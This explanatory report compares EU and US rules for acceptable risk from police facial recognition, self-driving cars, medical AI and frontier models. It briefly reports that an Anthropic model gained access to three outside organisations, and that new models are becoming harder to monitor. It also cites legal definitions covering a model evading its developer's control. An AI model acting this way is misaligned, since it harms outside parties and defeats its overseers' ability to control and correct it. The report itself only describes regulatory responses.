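Nobody has to prove at any stage that a model is safe. Compulsory testing before release would change that, but it might come too late for some dangers. AISI says risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A model that a company uses only internally may also never undergo a pre-release test.

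## The European Union's four rules for four kinds of AI

Britain's rules come from different departments and decades, so some of the differences between them may be accidents of history. The European Union (EU) offers a cleaner comparison. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a single AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Yet the same lawmakers set four different thresholds for police biometrics, vehicles, medical devices and general-purpose models, and none is a binding limit on probability and severity.

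### A ban on live police identification, with exceptions

Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of uses. One is "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in public places, which covers live facial recognition of the kind the Metropolitan Police use. The ban has applied since February 2025. Police may use the technology only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
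- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Even then, the member state must have passed a law that permits such use, and that law may permit less than the Act does. Before each use, a court or an independent authority must agree that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, so scanning a crowd for anybody on a general watchlist would be hard to justify.

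The ban does not depend on a system's false alert rate, so using a system without authorisation is equally illegal whether it makes one mistake in a billion faces or one in a thousand. The Act covers accuracy in its separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification. The maker must declare how accurate the system is, but the Act sets no minimum. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police from this check where it would be disproportionate.

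The ban is a compromise between a Parliament that wanted no exceptions and governments that wanted more freedom for their police. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed three exceptions in 2021. Its exception for suspects covered the 32 offences on the European arrest warrant list, provided they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove all three exceptions. The deal that December restored them but halved the list of offences and raised the sentence threshold to four years. The negotiators decided which crimes justify scanning a crowd but did not set an acceptable error rate.

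The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added two more bans. Since 2 December they have applied to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even these bans contain a kind of threshold. A company that did not intend its image generator for this purpose breaks the rule only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, though the regulation gives no figure for "sufficiently".

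### A number in a footnote for automated vehicles

The AI Act hardly applies to cars. Its first annex lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as medical devices. Only a few articles apply to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes technical rules for them.

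This split dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal and follows an older division in EU law. For cars and aircraft, the law sets detailed technical rules, and public authorities approve each type of product. For most products in Section A, the law sets general requirements, and the maker shows that its product meets them, often with an independent assessor. The drafters kept both systems and fitted the AI rules around them.

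The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. A vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk, meaning that its overall risk must be no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The maker defines its own criteria for judging this, but must take account of accident data, the state of the art and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", where such information is available.

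A footnote to this duty suggests that "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", or one death in 10 million hours, "could be considered for market introduction". The figure is a non-binding example, and a maker may use another metric or method if it can demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Still, a maker whose own estimate was ten times higher would presumably need a strong justification.

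The Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. That data includes accidents caused by drunk and distracted drivers, so the figure seems closer to today's average driver than to the careful and competent driver in the British standard. The figure matches the aviation objective for all of an aircraft's systems, but that objective is measured in accidents, each of which might kill hundreds of people.

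Nobody could confirm the figure from road experience before the first sale. It would take 30 million hours of driving without a death to be 95% confident that a fleet meets it. Under the scheme in place since 2022, makers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. Running 12 hours a day, 1,500 vehicles would need more than four and a half years to drive that many hours. The maker therefore has to rely on simulation, track tests and argument, and the approval authority checks the maker's work through audits and tests.

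The regulation's binding limits apply to particular situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle may still hit them, but it must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

When another car cuts in, an automated vehicle's duty to avoid a crash depends on how much time is left before impact. Suppose the vehicle is closing on the other car at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second. The rules assume it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so its braking distance divided by the closing speed is 16.7 ÷ (2 × 6) = 1.39 seconds. Adding 0.1 seconds to react and half of the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force gives 1.64 seconds. The vehicle must avoid the crash if more time than that is left and the other car was visible for long enough beforehand.

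For a shuttle with standing passengers, the figure is 3.63 seconds, because the rules assume gentler braking. Hard braking could throw these passengers to the floor, so the regulation protects them by allowing a greater risk to people in the other car. Britain's draft safety principles contain no trade-off this explicit.

A July 2021 draft, which the European Commission (2021) circulated with comments from governments and industry, already called for makers to state their own acceptance criteria. In the margin, the Commission's Joint Research Centre asked for a quantitative description of the vehicle's behaviour. The final regulation includes both elements, setting fixed requirements for situations that engineers can reproduce on a track and leaving the maker to set criteria for the overall risk. According to the recitals, which give the reasons for the regulation, such complex systems need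 the maker's documentation as well as tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the vehicle rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. It added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, and was a step towards allowing unlimited sales of cars with this feature. While parking itself, the car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. This is realistic because, on the assumptions above, a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in about eight metres.

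### Medical devices under two laws

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment decision is in Class IIa or above, so an independent body must assess it. It is in Class IIb if the decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that discharges patients with suspicious moles might well be in Class III alongside heart valves, two classes above where Britain would probably put it. The basic test is the same weighing of risks against benefits that Britain took from earlier EU law.

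AI in a device that needs independent assessment generally also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Its maker must use suitably representative data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The maker must also reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". This is the closest the Act comes to a general threshold for high-risk AI, and the maker judges first, as under device law. The duty on data may matter more for the skin cancer tool, because a maker that had trained it mainly on pale skin would have to find and address that gap.

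None of these duties applies yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of simplifications known as the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about which products should stay directly under the Act, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The law they passed in July delayed the duties as follows:

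| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery moved to Section B, so the Commission will write AI requirements into machinery law instead. Medical devices stayed in Section A with what Mondaq calls "a more limited mechanism". By August 2027 the Commission has to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit for products whose own law already gives equal or better protection. It may not lower the overall level of protection, so the limits should remove duplicated paperwork without relaxing the threshold. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a separate revision of device law.

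The delay could have a larger effect than it seems, because a maker that sells even one unit of a device before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Devices intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. For other devices, the rule gives makers a reason not to improve their software.

### A computing threshold and a code for general-purpose models

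General-purpose models had no product law of their own, and the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for them. Parliament proposed rules in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and suggested that companies follow codes of conduct instead. The December compromise included binding duties and left the details to a code of practice.

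The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, although the danger would be almost the same.

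The Act allows for this to some extent. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, but it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. The threshold determines which companies must assess systemic risk but does not limit how much risk they may create.

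The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets no maximum acceptable probability of disaster and leaves that limit to the companies. Every signatory must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and justifies how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin and promise to go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

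This is close to what companies do voluntarily in Britain, but in the EU they have to defend their criteria to a regulator and make clear who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

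The code has limited legal force. A company can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties, but signing does not create a legal presumption that it complies. A company that has not signed must show compliance in some other way. The July 2026 law removed the Commission's power to approve such a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Foreign developers would find it much harder to give up the EU market than the British one.

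### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these are not enough, it can demand information, evaluate the model, order the company to reduce a risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

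The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. MLex reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers such a statement new in connection with specific incidents.

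Those incidents have become the first real test of the Act's reach. The OpenAI hack of the summer hit Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

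Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these cases, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The counterargument is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. But it applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and a company could argue that an unreleased model is not yet one of these. If the exemption applies, the EU will have the same gap as Britain for models that companies use only internally.

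In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urges the EU to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter's signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results. The trigger for these duties also relies on self-reporting, since a developer usually makes the first estimate of its own training compute.

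### Whether the Act is incoherent

The AI Act is based on risk, but it is not equally strict with equally risky systems. Police may scan faces live at a station only for one of three permitted purposes and with prior authorisation. If they record the same crowd and search the footage the next day, the ban on live scanning does not apply. They can then seek authorisation up to 48 hours after starting, and may need none to identify a suspect for the first time. Wrong matches could be just as common in either case. Similarly, machinery moved from one section of the annex to the other in 2026, although the machines had become no less dangerous.

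The usual reply is that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety, and leaves safety to existing product law where it can. According to the recitals to the ban, live scanning can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining protests. It affects everyone who walks past, however accurate the software is, and a court has to judge whether the intrusion is justified. For cars and devices, experienced authorities already check safety, and a second system would add cost and might contradict the first. The change for machinery mainly affects who writes the rules, because the Commission must still put equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

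This explains well why the rules take different forms, but less convincingly how strict they are. Someone who fears being identified at a protest has nearly as much to fear from a search of the recording as from a live camera. Cars and medical devices can both kill people, yet only the vehicle rules suggest an acceptable death rate. The appeal to existing law also fails for general-purpose models, because there was no existing law for their rules to follow. Some of the harms the code covers could kill far more people than any car, yet lawmakers let the developers decide how much risk of those harms is acceptable.

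### The EU's rules and the five questions

| Question | Live police identification | Automated vehicles | Medical AI | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts? | Surveillance and its effect on rights | Deaths and injuries on the road | Harm to patients and, under the AI Act, to their rights | Large-scale harm |
| Against what baseline? | A public place without scanning | A manually driven vehicle | The benefit to the patient | None set in law |
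| How much is allowed? | No use outside three purposes | No more than the baseline, with 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour as an example | Whatever the benefits outweigh | Whatever the company can justify |
| Who decides? | Lawmakers, then a court or independent authority for each use | The maker, then an approval authority | The maker, then an independent assessor | The company, though the Commission can intervene |
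| Who must prove it, and when? | Police, normally before each use | The maker, before sale and during use | The maker, before sale and during use | The company, by the time of release and afterwards |

EU lawmakers themselves decided how much risk is acceptable only for police biometrics. For the other three kinds of AI, a company makes the first judgement, and the rules differ in who has to agree with it. A driverless shuttle cannot go on sale until an approval authority accepts the maker's case that the risk is acceptable, and a diagnostic tool needs an independent assessor's certificate. The developer of a general-purpose model has to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, but it can release the model without waiting for approval.

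## The United States: federal rules by sector and state laws on frontier models

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Federal agencies apply older laws on consumer protection, cars and medical devices to AI, and some states have added their own laws. The same product can therefore be subject to federal and state rules that accept different levels of risk, and the level each government accepts also varies by sector.

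### Facial recognition in shops and on the street

No general federal statute covers facial recognition, so there is no federal limit on its error rate. A White House memorandum of April 2025 governs federal agencies' own use of AI. Before using a "high-impact" system, such as one that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must also train the operators and monitor the results. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, and the agency that wants to use the system also judges whether the conditions have been met.

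Immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 2025 to photograph people on the street and search for their faces in government databases. British police also run face searches from phones, but against custody photographs. The American databases include pictures of travellers at the border, most of whom have never been arrested. According to a Department of Homeland Security document made public in 2025, people can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

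Private companies face a stricter regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In December 2023 it applied this test to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC's complaint describes thousands of false matches, which were more common in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person on the watchlist, in over 130 shops across the country. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after another false match.

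The settlement barred Rite Aid, which has since closed, from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC based its case on missing precautions, without saying what rate of false alerts would have been acceptable. Among other failures, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, had put poor photographs on the watchlist and had barely trained its staff. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police for a similar failure but did not stop the force from using the technology.

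### How a self-driving car reaches American roads

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and can investigate afterwards. In Britain and the EU, by contrast, an authority has to approve a self-driving car before it goes on sale.

Those standards mostly describe equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, and none yet specifies how well software must drive. A company that adds driving software to an ordinary car can therefore meet every federal standard without proving anything about the software. A car with no brake pedal might drive better but has more trouble meeting the standards, because they assume a human driver.

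Two companies have dealt with this problem differently. Amazon's Zoox applied for an exemption for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, and received one in July 2026. Tesla certified its Cybercab itself, and NHTSA is now investigating how it did so for up to 1,000 cars (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Carmakers in the United States normally certify their own cars, and the dispute is over whether they can do so for a car that lacks controls the standards mention.

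Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026). To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find the vehicle as safe as an equivalent one that met the waived standards. This baseline applies to the vehicle's equipment. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said it still wanted to make sure the driving system would work properly, and the agency has required extra reports on crashes and on cars that stop where they shouldn't. Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge passengers (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

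Once cars are on the road, NHTSA relies mainly on recalls. Federal law defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury, and requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with defects that create such a risk. The law gives no figure for "unreasonable", so the agency and the company argue about each defect. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Waymo's cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

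NHTSA finds out about many problems through a standing order that requires companies operating automated vehicles to report every crash in which somebody alleges an injury or an airbag inflates, along with many minor crashes. Police learn far less about crashes involving human drivers. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police.

NHTSA now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. Britain's draft principles also describe good driving, but leave officials to judge whether a car has achieved it. An exact test would be more predictable for companies, though they might design cars to do well on the test. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake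 pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive.

### The SELF DRIVE bill

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would create a safety standard, allow cars without manual controls and override state laws on self-driving vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had drafted it with Republican Bob Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

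Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft would let companies deploy vehicles without even a minimal federal safety evaluation and would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does. Supporters argue that a single national standard would bring safer cars to more roads sooner. States and cities meanwhile make their own choices. In November, a bill on driverless cars stalled in a Washington, D.C. council committee amid concerns about jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

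Congress has come closer to agreement on trucks. A large transportation bill, which a House committee approved 62 to 2 in May, would give the government two years to write a standard for automated commercial vehicles. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case that the vehicle performs "at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle" (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Like Britain's standard, this compares the vehicle with a human driver, but it omits the words "careful and competent", so regulators could read it as meaning the average driver. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, hopes to include self-driving rules in the Senate's version, the Miami Herald reports. In mid-November campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch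 Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### Waymo's crash record

Because the United States has no entry test for self-driving cars, the best evidence about their safety comes from their record on the road. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison of the company's cars with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers over the same distance.

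The company has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Waymo gives these rates for crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault:

| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
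| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, but the human rate is more than three times higher in San Francisco, which accounts for most of the difference between the two percentages. A rule that required cars to match local drivers would therefore be much easier to meet in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

The researchers calculate the human rate from police records and miles driven, excluding freeways. They adjust it for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, then raise it to account for unreported injury crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall only from 82% to 74%.

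The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, independently reached a similar conclusion. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the institute compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

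The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of that study. Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, and its cars often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people in it to injure. Empty cars can't explain the results for pedestrians, since an empty car can hurt a pedestrian as badly as a full one. In Waymo's latest data, seven of its crashes injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The lack of freeway driving is a more serious limit, because Waymo suspended its freeway service after the construction-zone failures.

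Both studies use the average driver as their baseline, so neither directly tests the British standard. But Waymo would fail that standard on injury crashes only if careful and competent drivers had over 80% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. That seems unlikely, although nobody has measured it and British roads differ from those in Phoenix. Deaths remain harder to judge because Waymo's 271 million miles are less than half of the 600 million needed to check a rate of one death per 200 million miles.

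A good average can also hide a specific failure. A car that almost never hits pedestrians would do well in these statistics even if it drove past stopped school buses. But a British official could suspend its authorisation over a single traffic infraction.

### How California ended Cruise's permits

States license drivers and control access to their roads, and some use that power to require permits for driverless cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit if it finds that a company's cars are unsafe for the public or that the company misrepresented safety information. In October 2023 it did so on both grounds.

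On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

The department suspended the permits on 24 October. It said Cruise had shown officials video only up to the car's first stop, which left out the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers the company hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had internet trouble, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December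 2024.

The dragging revealed a fault in software that every Cruise car shared, although one crash provides very little evidence about a fleet's average risk. A careful human driver might also have hit the woman, but would probably have stayed put afterwards. Cruise's lack of candour also mattered, because regulators who depend on a company's evidence can't easily judge its safety once they stop trusting that evidence.

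### Medical AI: as safe as an earlier device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical AI before it is sold. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most medical AI goes through an easier process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate.

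The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's public list in October 2023, about 97% had taken this route. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, so its maker has to use a separate procedure for novel devices. Once the FDA accepts that device, other makers can cite it as a predicate.

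The baseline is an existing product, so its quality depends on what the FDA accepted in the past. The Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this kind of review focuses on equivalence rather than safety. Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose reviewers accept a new cancer detector if its detection rate is within one percentage point of its predicate's, because a trial can't reliably measure a smaller difference. If the first device detected 95% of cancers, its fifth successor could detect only 90%, even though each passed a fair comparison. Reviewers can prevent this by also comparing new devices with earlier predicates, and real products often improve from one generation to the next.

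The FDA does use explicit numbers for some products. The IDx-DR system detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. Before testing it in a trial with 900 patients, its maker agreed that it should detect more than 85% of cases and clear more than 82.5% of people without the disease. The results were 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised the system as a novel device in 2018. Regulators who know a product's exact purpose can evidently set a numerical threshold for it even when the general law contains none.

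In 2016 Congress exempted from FDA review medical software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the reasons for them and the software doesn't analyse medical images. Under FDA guidance from 2022, software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, generally didn't qualify. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026, and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

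This change lets more risk reach patients without review, though the test for reviewed products stays the same. Like Britain's exemption for software that writes up consultations, it relies on doctors to check the output. A tool that examines photographs of moles would still need clearance because it analyses images. A general chatbot that answers patients' questions would not qualify for the American exemption, but as in Britain, it may not count as a device.

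### No federal threshold for frontier models

Congress had set no limit on the risk from frontier models by November 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several states have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that the computing threshold has no strong technical basis. No model on the market exceeded it in 2023, and the first was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also make a very capable small model by training it on a larger model's answers, which takes far less computing power. The fixed threshold will therefore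 cover more and more ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California enacted the first of the state laws, known as SB 53, in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to either of two outcomes from a single incident:

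- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, not counting falls in share prices

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

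Both parts are necessary. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people one at a time, the deaths would not count, because they would not come from a single incident and the advice would fit none of the three categories. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count either.

The definition also partly solves the problem of a rising baseline. It excludes information from a model if people could get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information that is available in a library, but not information that is available only from a competitor's model.

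SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenues above $500 million. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies fall under it. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. This reporting on internal use addresses a gap in Britain's arrangements. The company must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

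None of this limits how much risk a company may create. Suppose a company's framework said it would release any model with less than a 5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. SB 53 would require the company to publish that policy and follow it, but would not prohibit it from taking that much risk. Like the EU's computing threshold, the 50-person figure only triggers obligations. It determines which risks a company has to assess and disclose.

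A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a strict promise carries more legal risk than a lax one. A company that promises to keep a risk below 0.1% and reaches 1% could face a penalty, while one that promises 5% and reaches 4% would not. Companies may weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Publicity is the main pressure toward stricter promises, since customers, journalists and legislators can read them.

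The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, while the EU can fine such a company up to 3%.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 was also weakened as it moved through the legislature. A draft that the California State Assembly analysed would have required outside audits from 2030, though its threshold for harm was higher, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries rather than 50.

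There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, says that policymakers could entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed by acting late. SB 53 is meant to generate the evidence for later rules. Whether it does will depend on what companies report, and the law lets them redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

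### New York, Illinois and the attempts to override the states

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In March 2026 the state amended the law to bring it much closer to California's, including the same definition of covered models. Illinois has followed with SB 315, which uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls required transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

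The agreement between the states makes compliance easier, but it also means none of them is testing a cap on risk. If the purpose is to learn which rules work, some variety would be useful.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. A bipartisan House draft would put the same computing threshold into federal law.

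Overriding the state laws without a federal standard would leave frontier models with fewer rules than they have now. A strong federal law would be better than three similar state ones, because many of the possible harms cross state borders. The SELF DRIVE Act raises the same difficulty for cars, because it would limit the states' authority over driverless vehicles, and a state took Cruise off the road by suspending its permit.

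### Governments that disagree with themselves

The federal government requires evidence before a company sells most diagnostic AI, but it lets companies put driving software on the road and investigates only if something seems wrong. It punished a pharmacy chain for scanning customers with a poorly tested system, while its own immigration officers scan people who can't refuse. This is partly because the FTC polices businesses and has no authority over those officers.

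States are no more consistent. California can take a robotaxi company's cars off the road if it finds them unsafe, but SB 53 gives it no power to withdraw a frontier model. A robotaxi company that misleads the state about safety can lose its permit, as Cruise did, while a frontier developer that does the same faces a fine of up to $1 million. A strict 2008 Illinois law requires private companies to get consent before collecting face scans but exempts state and local government. Local rules can differ too. San Francisco, for example, has barred its police from using facial recognition since 2019.

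### The five questions in the United States

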